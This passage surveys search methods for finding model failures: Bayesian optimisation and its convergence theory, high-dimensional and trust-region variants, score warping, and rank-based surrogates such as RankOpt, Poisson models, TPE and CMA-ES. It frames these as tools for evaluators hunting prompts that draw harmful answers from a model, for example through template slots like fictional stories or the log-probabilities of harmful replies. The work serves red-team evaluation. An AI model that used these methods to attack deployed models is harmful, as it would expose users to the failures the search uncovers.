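The proof needs a kernel, such as a Matérn kernel, for which uncertainty stays positive in unvisited regions. The squared-exponential kernel does not meet this condition, because it assumes functions so smooth that queries in one region can remove all uncertainty about another. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (2011) gives cases where the search then fails to converge. Vazquez and Bect leave open whether expected improvement converges for every continuous score, and their theorems do not cover scores with jumps. If the evaluator has a finite candidate pool, the guarantee holds but is of little use, since it means only that the search will eventually try every input in the pool.

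Bull shows that, for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d dimensions, no method can shrink the worst-case gap to the maximum faster than n^(−ν/d) after n queries. With ν = 5/2 and ten dimensions, halving the gap at this rate takes 16 times as many queries. For expected improvement, he proves a rate of only n^(−1/d) when ν is above 1, and at that rate halving the gap takes 1,024 times as many. Choosing a fixed share of the queries at random, as AdaRankOpt does, restores the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

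As with RankOpt's bound, these rates don't show that learning from scores helps. Bull proves that an evenly spread set of queries, fixed before any scores are known, also achieves the best rate. He expects any good adaptive method to beat it in practice, even though no method has a better worst-case rate.

Srinivas and colleagues analyse the upper confidence bound instead. They measure regret, which is the gap between the maximum and the score of each query, added up over all T queries. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap goes to zero, and the best query does at least as well as the average one. When the score is a random draw from the Gaussian process and the evaluator has a finite pool, they prove that with high probability

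total regret ≤ √(C · T · β_T · γ_T),

where C depends only on the noise and β_T is the value of β at the last query. The important quantity is γ_T, the most that T queries could reveal about the score under the assumed kernel. If inputs are strongly correlated, the first few queries reveal nearly everything and γ_T grows slowly. If they are independent, every query reveals as much as the last, γ_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound never becomes useful.

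For the squared-exponential kernel in a continuous space, γ_T grows at most like (ln T)^(d+1). This growth is slow for large enough T, but in ten dimensions with 500 queries the expression already exceeds 500 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that budget.

The theory also requires a lot of exploration. For a pool of 12,016 inputs and 500 queries, the theorem's formula at 95% confidence gives a √β of about 7, so the search adds about seven standard deviations to every prediction. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing β by five. Their other main theorem covers any score in the kernel's function space, as long as the evaluator knows a limit on its norm. It requires a √β of more than 480 by the 500th query, even if γ is only 1. With a √β that large, the predicted scores would have almost no effect on which inputs the search chose, so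 the versions people run don't come with the guarantee.

### When the model's parameters are wrong

All these results assume that the evaluator fixes the kernel in advance. In practice, the software estimates the kernel's parameters from the same few scores that guide the search.

A length scale that is too long makes the search overconfident. Suppose the evaluator has queried two points on a dial, 0.2 and 0.5. With a length scale of 0.5, the standard deviation at the midpoint, 0.35, is 0.06. With a length scale of 0.05, it is 1.00. The first model practically rules out a narrow band of failures around 0.35, even though neither query fell inside it. The second model doesn't rule it out, but it also gets almost no information from the two queries about the rest of the dial. Neither length scale suits a score with one cliff and long gentle slopes, because these kernels apply the same length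 scale everywhere.

Another parameter is the overall scale of variation, which multiplies all the standard deviations. Bull proves that the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of it can stop expected improvement from ever finding the maximum, even for smooth functions. The estimate divides a bounded quantity by the number of queries, so the model's uncertainty keeps shrinking even in regions where no queries have been made. Bull fixes this by leaving out the division, which restores the convergence rates. His counterexample is an ordinary-looking function with flat stretches, which have probability zero under a Gaussian process. Scores from a grader with only a few possible marks have many flat stretches.

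Bull also points out that when all the scores so far are equal, the estimated scale is zero, so expected improvement is zero everywhere and the rule gives no basis for choosing between candidates. An evaluator looking for rare failures with a pass/fail grader will be in this position, and can do no better than random search, until the first failure turns up.

### Many coordinates

Researchers long believed that Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process stops working at around 20 dimensions. The typical distance between two random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between two points at that distance falls from 0.51 in two dimensions to 0.04 in ten and 0.0003 in 24. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024)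 calculates that in 24 dimensions even 5,000 evenly spread queries would be effectively independent under such a model.

Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, in that case, expected improvement keeps making small changes to the best input found so far instead of exploring new regions. If the best score is two standard deviations above the average and the queries so far look independent, the next query must have a correlation of at least 0.75 with the best input. In the 24-dimensional example, this puts the next query within 0.38 of the best input, while random points are about 2 apart.

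To fix this, they expect length scales to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of coordinates. This keeps the typical correlation the same in any dimension, at about 0.14 for their preferred setting. They also fix the overall scale at 1 so that it can't shrink during the search. With these two changes, plain Bayesian optimisation beat or nearly matched specialised methods on five practical tasks with 124 to 6,392 coordinates, such as car design and the control of simulated robots.

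Later work suggests that the length scales are only part of the explanation. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi find that short starting length scales make the gradients too small for the fitting procedure to follow, so the length scales stay at their starting values. The acquisition function is also flat far from the data, and the software that maximises it may return one of its random starting points. On the two robot tasks, a version with both problems behaved like random search. Starting from longer length scales helps, and so does adding candidates that change about 20 coordinates of the best inputs so far. Papenmeier et al. conclude that at around 1,000 dimensions, good results come from searching locally rather than from an accurate model of the score.

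*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives this view more support. Doumont and colleagues replace the usual kernel with a linear one, which gives about the simplest possible model. A plain linear model always sends the next query to the edge of the space and often does badly. After they map the inputs onto a sphere, which removes the edge, it matches the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 coordinates and 1,000 queries. On most tasks the linear model is worse than a standard one at predicting the scores of evenly spread inputs. It does about as well as the standard one on the inputs the search goes on to choose, perhaps because these lie close together and almost any function looks linear up close. Doumont and colleagues say they can't fully explain the result.

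There may also be too little data to fit a separate length scale for each coordinate. The length scales affect the model's fit only through the distances between pairs of queried inputs. Ten queries make 45 pairs, so with more than 45 coordinates, some changes to the length scales have no effect on the fit but do change the model's predictions elsewhere. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, show this and find that a single shared length scale often works better, even on functions whose coordinates have different length scales. Separate length scales worked better when those differences were most extreme.

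A thousand queries can't survey a space of 6,392 dimensions, but they can make a fairly bad input worse. That is useful to an evaluator who already has a partial failure, though success in this many dimensions doesn't show that the search would find a rare failure of a new kind. Papenmeier and colleagues also warn that two of the most popular test problems have a simple structure that favours long length scales, so researchers may be tuning their methods to the tests.

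### Trust regions

Trust-region methods restrict the search to a local region. TuRBO, the best-known one, places a box around the best input found so far and chooses the next query from inside it. The box grows after several improvements in a row and shrinks after several failures to improve. TuRBO can run several boxes at once, which gives it some chance of finding separate failures of the model.

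Tang and Paulson (2026) show in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* that shrinking the box isn't enough to make the model informative. Distances inside a box of fixed side still grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. With a length scale of 0.5 and 40 or more dimensions, queries in a box of side 0.4 still look nearly independent, while in a box of side 0.1 the model may be too smooth to pick up local detail. They set the length scale in proportion to both the side of the box and the square root of the dimension. Their version found better inputs than TuRBO and plain Bayesian optimisation on three test functions in 50 and 100 dimensions, and on a 60-dimensional route-planning task.

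### Warping the scores

A Gaussian process assumes that scores roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, and failure scores often don't. Peng and colleagues fit one to a function with a narrow central peak, exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the centre. The model fits the peak well but the flat surroundings poorly. At distances of 3 and 4 the function's values are 0.011 and 0.0003, so a model fitted to the raw values can hardly tell them apart. Their logarithms are −4.5 and −8, and the function's logarithm is a smooth dome that rises towards the peak from every point.

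Fitting the surrogate to a transformed score like this is called warping. The evaluator can choose the transformation or estimate it from the data. The transformation has to be increasing so that the worst input stays the worst, but it still changes the acquisition function, because expected improvement is then measured in the transformed units.

Warping can remove a jump only if the score makes the same jump everywhere. If every score above 0.5 is raised by 100, a warp can subtract the 100. But if the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.95 in one place and rises smoothly through the same values in another, no increasing warp can close the gap without merging different scores.

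Warping doesn't help with a pass/fail grader either. Suppose 499 of 500 queries pass with a score of 0 and one fails with a score of 1. After the usual rescaling, the failure is 22 standard deviations above the mean. Any increasing transformation still leaves two values, and rescaling them gives the same result as before.

### Categories, strings and other surrogates

A Gaussian process needs a measure of similarity between inputs, but the inputs don't have to be points in space. Srinivas and colleagues mention kernels for graphs, sets and lists. For a prompt template with several slots, a simple kernel multiplies the correlation by a fixed factor, say 0.7, for every slot that differs, so prompts that differ in two slots have a correlation of 0.49. String kernels compare texts by the fragments they share. With these kernels, the evaluator assumes which changes matter instead of assuming smoothness,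 and that assumption can be wrong too. According to Papenmeier and colleagues, later work found that COMBO and BODi, two methods for combinatorial inputs, had benefited from special structure in the problems used to evaluate them.

The similarities can also come from data. In one experiment, Srinivas and colleagues looked for the hottest of 46 temperature sensors in a building. They computed the correlations between sensors from earlier readings and used these as the kernel, without assuming anything about distance. An evaluator who has run the same pool of prompts on many earlier models could build a kernel the same way, treating two prompts as similar if the same models failed on both. A handful of earlier models wouldn't be enough, because they can't provide reliable correlations for thousands of prompts.

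A random forest can replace the Gaussian process as the surrogate. It averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs by yes-or-no questions and predicts a constant within each group. It can represent jumps and categories directly, and the disagreement between trees serves as a measure of uncertainty. This measure is less reliable far from the data, where the trees may all agree only because none was fitted to data there. Neural networks are another option, and Peng and colleagues train theirs on the ranking of the scores.

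In *SemanticOpt*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran one Bayesian optimisation package with three surrogates: a Gaussian process, a random forest, and a neural network combined with a Gaussian process. They used the runs to train a language model to optimise, and kept whichever surrogate had done best after 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps, which suggests that none of them always won. Bayesian optimisation therefore doesn't require a smooth score, but the convergence results above assume one and don't carry over to a search that uses a random forest.

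## What is gained and lost by keeping only the order of the scores

Most surrogates predict the score of an untried input by averaging the scores of similar inputs, so their predictions depend on the scale of the scores, which is often arbitrary. A method that uses only the order of the scores avoids this problem but ignores any useful information in their sizes.

### When the scale is arbitrary

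Suppose a surrogate predicts a candidate's score as the mean of its two neighbours' scores. Candidate A lies between inputs that scored 0.1 and 0.9, and candidate B between inputs that scored 0.44 and 0.46. The predictions are 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, so the search queries A. If the evaluator had recorded the square root of each score instead, the predictions would be 0.63 and 0.67, and the search would query B. The four scored inputs rank in the same order either way, so a rank-based method would make the same choice on both scales.

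The problem arises when one scale is curved relative to another. Linear changes of scale don't cause it, because the usual software rescales all scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the score is the probability that a language model gives a certain harmful answer. A's neighbours have probabilities of one in a million and 0.1, and B's have 0.01 and 0.02. The mean probability is higher for A (0.05 against 0.015), but the mean base-10 logarithm is higher for B (−1.85 against −3.5). Similarly, an image classifier's loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label, and this loss has no upper limit. Evaluators can instead use one minus that probability, which ranks the images identically but can't exceed 1.

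When a judge (a person or model) grades each output, a rise from 2 to 3 may not represent the same change as a rise from 8 to 9, but a surrogate that averages the marks treats the two as equal.

A rank-based method is guaranteed to be unaffected only by rescalings that keep the scores in the same order. If a ten-token answer has a total log-probability of −20 and a fifty-token answer has −50, the first is more likely in total, but the second is more likely per token (−1 on average, against −2). Switching from totals to averages reverses the order, so the evaluator still has to decide whether the total or the average measures failure.

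Gelly, Ruette and Teytaud (2007) prove in *Comparison-Based Algorithms are Robust and Randomized Algorithms are Anytime* that using the sizes of scores as well as their order gives a deterministic search no better worst-case guarantee if the scale could be anything. Suppose a deterministic search is guaranteed to come within some distance of the optimum after N queries, for a class of scores that includes every increasing rescaling of its members. Then some search that only compares scores has the same guarantee.

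The proof runs the original search on invented scores. The first input gets 0. An input that ranks above all earlier ones gets slightly more than the previous highest score, one that ranks below them all gets slightly less than the previous lowest, and any other input gets the midpoint of its two neighbours' scores. These invented scores are an increasing rescaling of the real ones, so the original guarantee covers them. The argument also works for discrete inputs, provided each score has a single optimum.

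Newton's method, for example, uses a function's slope and curvature to estimate where its minimum is, then moves there. It reaches the minimum of x² in one step, but on √|x|, which ranks points in the same order as x², each step triples the distance to the minimum.

The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator knows something about the scale, for instance that the score is smooth in its original units. It also doesn't cover average performance, on which *Ordinal Bayesian Optimisation* (Picheny, Vakili and Artemev, 2019) gives some evidence. Its method fits a Gaussian process after transforming the scores and each input coordinate, using the order-preserving transformations that fit best. With 25 queries per run, the method clearly beat standard Bayesian optimisation on badly scaled and discontinuous functions of one or two coordinates. It did marginally worse on a four-dimensional function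 that suits the standard method. But the method also ignores distances between inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from ranking the scores.

Egunjobi (2025), in *Quantile-Scaled Bayesian Optimization Using Rank-Only Feedback*, uses a simpler method, similar to inventing scores as in the proof. The method replaces each rank with the matching quantile of a normal distribution and fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the resulting values. It beat random search on three small test functions, but Egunjobi did not compare it with Bayesian optimisation on the raw scores.

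### What the sizes can reveal

In the quadratic example used earlier for AdaRankOpt, the order of the scores at inputs 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 showed only that the peak was between 0.5 and 0.65. If the scores were 0.36, 0.84 and 0.96, an evaluator who used these values could solve for the quadratic and find its peak at exactly 0.6.

Large gaps between scores matter even when the score's shape is unknown. Suppose the failure threshold is 0.9 and the scores so far are 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.85. The last input is nearly a failure, so most people would search around it. If it had scored 0.08 instead, the ranking would be the same, and RankOpt would choose its next query in the same way.

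The order of n scores without ties carries at most log₂(n!) bits, because there are n! possible orders. For 64 scores this is about 296 bits, or 4.6 per query. Scores between 0 and 1 recorded to three decimals could carry about 10 bits each, or 640 in total, though the last digits may be mostly noise.

If a judge scores inputs with whole marks from 1 to 10, keeping only their order may lose no information. Once every mark has occurred at least once, the order and the ties determine each input's mark. A rank-based method then omits only the assumption that the marks are evenly spaced.

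### Lower bounds for search by comparison

*General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) uses a counting argument to limit how fast a search can find the worst input by comparing scores. Each comparison has two outcomes, so c comparisons can lead to at most 2^c different conclusions. If the worst input could be in any of N places, the search needs about log₂(N) comparisons to find it. In d dimensions, halving the distance to the worst input multiplies the number of places by 2^d, so it takes at least d more comparisons.

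The limit per query is looser, because a search can compare each new score with all the earlier ones. The nth score can take any of n ranks, so it gives up to log₂(n) bits. Many evolutionary algorithms use only part of this information because they record which inputs in each batch survive, which gives at most one bit per query.

Teytaud and Gelly construct a case where a full ranking is much more useful than yes-or-no answers. The search queries the d + 1 corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions), and the ranking of their scores determines which of (d + 1)! equal parts contains the optimum. In ten dimensions, 11 queries shrink the region by a factor of about 40 million, while 11 yes-or-no answers could shrink it by a factor of at most 2,048. However, they designed the score so that the ranking would locate the optimum this way, and a real model's score is unlikely to have this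 property.

These bounds are a poor guide to how many queries an evaluator will need. For the list of 12,016 inputs in the world-model experiments described earlier, the counting argument gives a minimum of only eight queries to identify the worst input with 95% probability. Yet most runs of standard Bayesian optimisation tried 64 inputs without even crossing the threshold. The bound assumes that every answer is as informative as possible, but choosing informative queries is the hard part. Teytaud and Fournier, in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, derive sharper limits, including for discrete inputs.

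The bounds also don't show that using the sizes of the scores makes a search faster. Teytaud and Gelly exclude methods that use the sizes because an exact real number can carry unlimited information, though noise removes much of that advantage.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, compare the two kinds of search under noise. They study functions with one smooth optimum and curvature between two fixed positive limits. If each score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then after T queries the worst-case error of any method, including those that use the sizes, is at least proportional to

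σ√(d/T).

They also give an algorithm that adjusts one coordinate at a time and only compares scores. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error is at most proportional to

σ√(d³/T).

Both expressions shrink in proportion to one over the square root of T, so halving the error takes four times as many queries with or without the sizes. One explanation is that scores near the optimum differ by less than the noise, so knowing their sizes adds little to knowing their order. The two expressions differ by a factor of d, so in ten dimensions the comparison method could need up to 100 times as many queries, though the proofs don't establish whether it does. *Evolution Strategies with Additive Noise* shows that the square-root rate is also the fastest possible rate for a wide family of evolution strategies, which search by making random changes to good inputs.

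The algorithm's guarantee relies on the score having a single smooth optimum. If the score has many peaks or jumps, the lower bound still applies, so no method can beat the square-root rate in the worst case, but comparisons are no longer guaranteed to reach that rate.

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to scores with many peaks, provided they belong to the function space of a known kernel. Its search submits two inputs at a time and gets back only which one wins. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two hidden scores. In each round, the search compares the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain, then drops every input that is unlikely to be the best.

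Dropping the weak inputs matters because when one input almost always beats another, seeing it win again adds almost no information about the difference between their scores. Earlier theory had to allow for such pairs, which added a factor that exceeds 22,000 when hidden scores range from −5 to 5. In later rounds only close competitors remain, so this factor drops out of the leading term.

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed is of the same order as the number of scores needed in standard Bayesian optimisation. They call the match informal because the known lower bound for scores assumes a different kind of noise. The match also does not account for constant and logarithmic factors, and each comparison takes two model outputs. Their experiments compare the method only with another preference-based method, so they don't test the conclusion directly.

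### When noise changes the order

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisson Process for Bayesian Optimization*, argue that ranks withstand noise better than scores do. If two inputs have true scores that differ by a gap g, and each observed score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of observing them in the right order is

Φ(g / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 84.1% when the gap is √2σ, although the paper prints 82.63%, and 97.7% when the gap is twice as large. They conclude that noise rarely disrupts a ranking, and their method treats the observed ranks as exact. In a test on a function of one coordinate with 15 queries, their model's predicted ranking stayed accurate as they added noise, while a Gaussian process's ranking got worse.

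The argument holds for most pairs of inputs but fails for pairs whose scores are close. Suppose 500 true scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 95% of all pairs will appear in the right order. But inputs next to each other in the true ranking differ by only 0.002, and will appear in the right order 51% of the time.

Many small peaks aren't a problem for a method that needs only a rough ranking. Peng and colleagues give the example of sin(20x) + 5x, which rises overall but falls over about 42% of its range. The straight line 5x still ranks any two points more than 0.4 apart in the same order as this function. Peng and colleagues therefore aim for a set of good inputs instead of the single best one, which also suits an evaluator who only needs to cross a threshold.

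AdaRankOpt needs every comparison to be correct. Even if each comparison is correct 97.7% of the time, twenty independent comparisons are all correct only 63% of the time.

A single misordered pair can steer the search away from the maximum. Suppose the true score rises steadily as the input goes from 0 to 1, and the evaluator has queried 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.92. Noise makes the input at 0.92 score slightly below the one at 0.9. No linear rule fits this order, so AdaRankOpt moves to quadratic rules, and every quadratic that fits has its peak between 0.71 and 0.91. The sampling area is now 0.52 to 0.92, which excludes the true maximum at 1. Until a later score rules out all the quadratics, the search can get past 0.92 only through its exploration draws, which land there about once in 125 queries. A Gaussian process that allowed for noise would barely change, since the two scores are almost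 the same.

AdaRankOpt also never goes back to a simpler structure. With repeated mistakes, it moves to increasingly complex rules, which exclude fewer candidates, so it becomes more like random search.

Malherbe and Vayatis suggest a relaxed version for noisy scores, which keeps every rule whose share of wrongly ordered pairs is within some margin of the lowest share any rule achieves. They propose taking the margin from standard statistical bounds, and expect that tolerating errors would also help on functions with many small bumps. They leave this version to future work.

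With a few hundred queries, the margin may be too wide to be useful. Even for one rule fixed in advance, a standard bound gives a margin of about 8 percentage points after 500 random queries, at 95% confidence. The highest-scoring input appears in only 499 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.4%. So if the ranking structure is flexible enough, the relaxed version could keep rules that rank the worst known failure last. That version also needs a new algorithm, because the linear program in AdaRankOpt can test whether an error-free rule exists but can't find the rule with the fewest errors.

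The alternative is to run each input several times and average the scores. Averaging m runs divides the noise by √m.

| True gap between two scores | Chance of the right order | Chance that 20 such comparisons are all right | Runs per input to raise this to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14σ | 54.0% | under 0.001% | 784 |
| 0.71σ | 69.1% | 0.06% | 32 |
| 1.41σ | 84.1% | 3.2% | 8 |
| 2.83σ | 97.7% | 63% | 2 |

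Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. At eight runs per input, a budget of 500 queries covers only 62 inputs. Repeating only the highest-scoring inputs takes fewer queries, and the world-model evaluators did this when they used fresh random seeds to re-test the failures they had found. AdaRankOpt can't save queries this way, because it gives as much weight to misordering two harmless inputs as to a mistake at the top of the ranking.

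### Ties and yes-or-no scores

When a grader returns only pass or fail, all inputs tie until the first failure, so neither approach has a trend to follow. A Gaussian process with fixed parameters can still spread out its queries by assuming that inputs near a pass will probably pass too, but the passes don't show in which direction the model does worse.

Malherbe and Vayatis assume that all scores are different when they describe how to implement AdaRankOpt, but their definitions also cover ties, because a rule that ranks two tied inputs differently counts as wrong. As long as all the scores observed so far are tied, the rule that ranks all inputs equally fits the data. That rule admits every candidate, so the search is random.

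The first failure makes the problem worse if we apply the definitions literally. With one coordinate, 499 passes and one failure, a polynomial must take the same value at all 499 passing inputs and a different value at the failure, which requires a degree of at least 499. A sensible implementation would ignore tied pairs and require only that failures rank above passes. The ranking rule would then be a classifier that separates failures from passes, with only one failure to learn from.

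When failures are rare, yes-or-no answers about whether an input fails are also nearly uninformative. If one input in 1,000 fails, the answer for a randomly drawn input carries about 0.011 bits on average, so 500 answers carry fewer than 6 bits. A full ranking of 500 inputs can carry up to 3,767 bits, although some of those would be noise.

A graded score can separate inputs that all pass. If one harmless reply gets a 4 out of 10 and the others get a 1, the search can favour prompts similar to the one that got the 4. But coarse grades still leave many ties. If 90% of inputs get the lowest mark, more than 80% of all pairs tie.

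Another way to get a graded score is to run each prompt several times and use the share of answers that fail. This works poorly when failures are rare. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing ten runs in a row, which ties it with prompts that never fail. If the evaluator can read the model's probabilities, the log-probability of a chosen harmful answer gives a much finer score without sampling, but it measures only that one answer.

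Any graded score may order inputs differently from their true severity. Suppose a judge gives a rude refusal a 6 and a polite reply with part of a dangerous recipe a 4. A search guided by these scores will favour inputs that produce rude replies. Using only the ranks doesn't help, because the order is wrong, and Bayesian optimisation would have the same problem.

Judges may order outputs more reliably if they compare two at a time. Kayal and colleagues note that numerical scores for prompts are often unrealistic to obtain, and that people are generally much more reliable at choosing between two prompts. The evaluator can store the model's outputs and reuse them, so extra comparisons take more judging time but no extra runs of the model. By the same count as before, sorting 64 outputs without ties takes at least 296 comparisons in the worst case, or nearly five per output. This is practical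 when judging costs much less than running the model, but not for something like PaperBench, where grading can cost more than the attempt.

An evaluator can also grade a few dozen outputs by hand before the search and check that the judge ranks them similarly, especially near the top. It seems safest to use the judge's graded score only for choosing queries, and to count failures with a separate, stricter test.

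## Other search methods that use only the order

A surrogate can learn from ranks alone and still attach an uncertainty to each prediction, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between RankOpt and standard Bayesian optimisation. Other methods don't have this kind of surrogate and use only the information about which of their samples scored highest.

Most tests of the rank-trained surrogates below use artificial functions or machine-learning tuning tasks, where a query means training a model with particular settings. These tests are only indirect evidence about failure search.

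### Turning ranks into scores

Egunjobi's approach, the simplest, replaces ranks with normal quantiles. The input that ranks r-th from the bottom among n queries gets the pseudo-score Φ⁻¹((r − 0.5)/n), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the earlier near-failure example, the scores 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.85 become −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, so the near-failure no longer stands out. After each query, the search recomputes every rank and refits its Gaussian process.

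A rank among a few queries is only a rough guide to how an input ranks among all possible inputs, so Egunjobi gives each pseudo-score its own noise level. With 100 queries, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 in the middle of the ranking and 0.68 at the top. The surrogate therefore gives the least weight to the top-ranked input, which interests an evaluator most. If that input is a near-failure among harmless neighbours, the surrogate may treat much of its lead over them as noise.

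The search uses only the ranks of the raw scores, so no monotone transformation of the scores can change its choices. In 20 runs of 35 queries each, the method reached an average of 0.58 on Branin, a two-dimensional function whose minimum is about 0.40. Random search, the only baseline, reached 1.45.

### Predicting how many inputs rank higher

Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to predict how many of the queried inputs score higher than a given input. They model this count with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts. One of their acquisition functions, expected ranking improvement, is the expected number of places by which a candidate beats a fixed rank, 5 by default. A candidate with a predicted count of 1 gets about 4.0, and one with a predicted count of 10 gets about 0.04.

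A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so the model's uncertainty depends only on the predicted rank. Two candidates with the same predicted rank have the same uncertainty, even if one is near a past query and the other is far from all of them. A Gaussian process would usually give the distant candidate higher uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary acquisition functions explore too little with this model. They therefore give candidates with poor predicted ranks a random value, so the search occasionally tries one. This is closer to AdaRankOpt's random draws than to exploration guided by a Gaussian process's uncertainty.

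They tested the method on four tuning problems, each with 62,208 possible settings, using 12 initial queries and 80 more. The table shows how far each search ended from the best setting, relative to random search, which is set to 1.

| Method | Naval | Parkinson | Protein | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian process, expected improvement | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.12 |
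| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Poisson model, confidence-bound version | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The Poisson model did best on all four, and the Gaussian process did worse than random search on two. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, and the spread between runs was often more than half the average.

A second test, which searched a pool of 15,625 neural-network designs, is closer to a search through a list of prompts. Each design had six slots, with five options per slot. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, the designs found by the Poisson model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 72.8% for the Gaussian process and 71.5% for random search. But on a six-dimensional test function, the Gaussian process led until around the 40th iteration, when the Poisson model overtook it, so an evaluator with very few queries might still prefer the Gaussian process.

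Wang and colleagues also trained the same network on the scores instead of the ranks. On two test functions, this version did much worse than both the Poisson model and the Gaussian process, so the neural network alone doesn't explain the gains. Their rank-based method, like Egunjobi's, is fully invariant to monotone transformations of the scores because it uses them only to sort the inputs.

### Learning from the whole ranking

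A surrogate can also give every input a predicted value and adjust these values until the observed order becomes likely. If input i has predicted value s_i, the chance that it takes first place is

exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where the sum runs over all the inputs in the ranking. The model then removes the winner, applies the same formula to the rest for second place, and multiplies the results. For three inputs with predicted values 2, 1 and 0, the chance of that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 49%.

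Khazi, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) base their method in *Deep Ranking Ensembles for Hyperparameter Optimization* on this formula. They train ten neural networks and convert each network's predicted values into ranks. Expected improvement then uses the average rank as the prediction and the disagreement between networks as the uncertainty. Their training also gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so an error in first place counts roughly 3.5 times as much as one in tenth place.

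On 86 tuning tasks, with 5 initial queries and 100 more, the method had the best average rank among those that learn from earlier tasks. Without earlier tasks, it came second to HEBO, a Bayesian method that transforms both the inputs and the scores. So a method that uses the raw scores can still beat a ranking model if it transforms them well.

In the most useful comparison here, Khazi and colleagues kept the same networks and changed only how they trained them. Every version that learned a ranking did better than the version that predicted the scores. The networks had already learned from other datasets, and an evaluator could train networks this way only with records of how earlier models did on similar inputs.

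Their full method isn't invariant to monotone transformations, because an extra network uses the raw scores to summarise the task. They left this network out when they compared training methods, so the ranking versions in that comparison used only the order.

Peng and colleagues use the same formula without the extra weight at the top, and test it on much larger inputs. They ran four existing Bayesian methods on 20 problems, built from four standard test functions in 600 to 1,000 dimensions. Replacing each method's usual surrogate with a network trained on the order improved results overall. TuRBO with this network placed 1.25 on average, and HEBO with it placed 1.75. The next best was HEBO with a similar network trained on the scores, at 3.75.

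The number of queries this took is unclear. Peng and colleagues gave TuRBO 500 rounds and HEBO 110 so that the methods would take similar computing time. Their algorithm queries the ten most promising candidates in each round, but they describe each method in the experiments as choosing one point at a time. A TuRBO run could therefore have used about 500 queries or about 5,000. Comparing the methods at equal computing time is also of little help to an evaluator who is limited mainly by the number of queries.

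It is also unclear whether the method is invariant. The network learns only the order of the scores, but the formula given for expected improvement compares the network's prediction with the best observed score. The network's output has no fixed relation to the scale of the scores, so the choice of the next query could still depend on their units.

*Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (Nguyen, Tay and colleagues, 2020) fitted a Gaussian process to rankings with the formula above, although Khazi and colleagues later wrote that Gaussian processes are "not directly applicable to ranking". The fit needs an approximation because ranks don't have the normally distributed noise that makes the usual equations exact.

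They also allow for ties by counting one input as the winner only if its noisy value is higher by at least a margin δ. If the true values differ by 1 and δ is 0.5, the better input wins 62% of the time, the worse one wins 18%, and the remaining 20% are ties. Nguyen and colleagues use this model only to pick the best input from a set. Full rankings are harder because A can tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C.

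### Splitting past queries into two groups

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) keeps every past query but uses very little of the ranking. It puts the highest-scoring share of the inputs, say 10%, in one group and the rest in another. It then estimates how common each kind of input is in each group, and queries the candidate with the highest ratio of the first estimate to the second.

Suppose an evaluator has tried 100 prompts built from a template. Six of the ten highest-scoring prompts use a fictional story, but only nine of the other 90 do. The proportions are 60% and 10%, so stories get a ratio of 6. Plain requests appear in one of the top ten and 45 of the others, so they get a ratio of 0.2. The search will therefore try more stories. The method only counts options, so it doesn't need a measure of distance between categories. But if it estimates each slot of the template separately,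 it can miss a failure that requires two particular options together.

TPE is invariant to monotone transformations because the split depends only on the order of the scores. It ignores the order within each group, so the highest-scoring prompt counts no more than the tenth-highest. In the tuning results above, it did better than the Gaussian process on Naval and Parkinson, worse on Protein and slightly worse on Slice.

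### Moving towards the highest-scoring samples

The cross-entropy method is simpler still, as it keeps only a probability distribution over inputs. In each round it draws a batch from this distribution, keeps about the top 10%, and fits a new distribution to them. If six of the top ten prompts use a story, the next batch will use one about 60% of the time. An option that none of the top ten use gets a probability of zero and is never drawn again, so practical versions usually mix in some of the old distribution. With batches of 100, a budget of 500 queries allows only five rounds.

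CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) works in a similar way on numerical inputs and is a common benchmark for new search methods. It draws each batch from a normal distribution, then moves the centre towards the higher-ranked samples and stretches the distribution in directions that have recently led to improvements. The standard batch size in ten dimensions is 10, so 500 queries allow 50 rounds. The matrix that describes the distribution's shape has 55 separate entries in ten dimensions but 125,250 in 500 dimensions, which is far more than 500 queries can determine.

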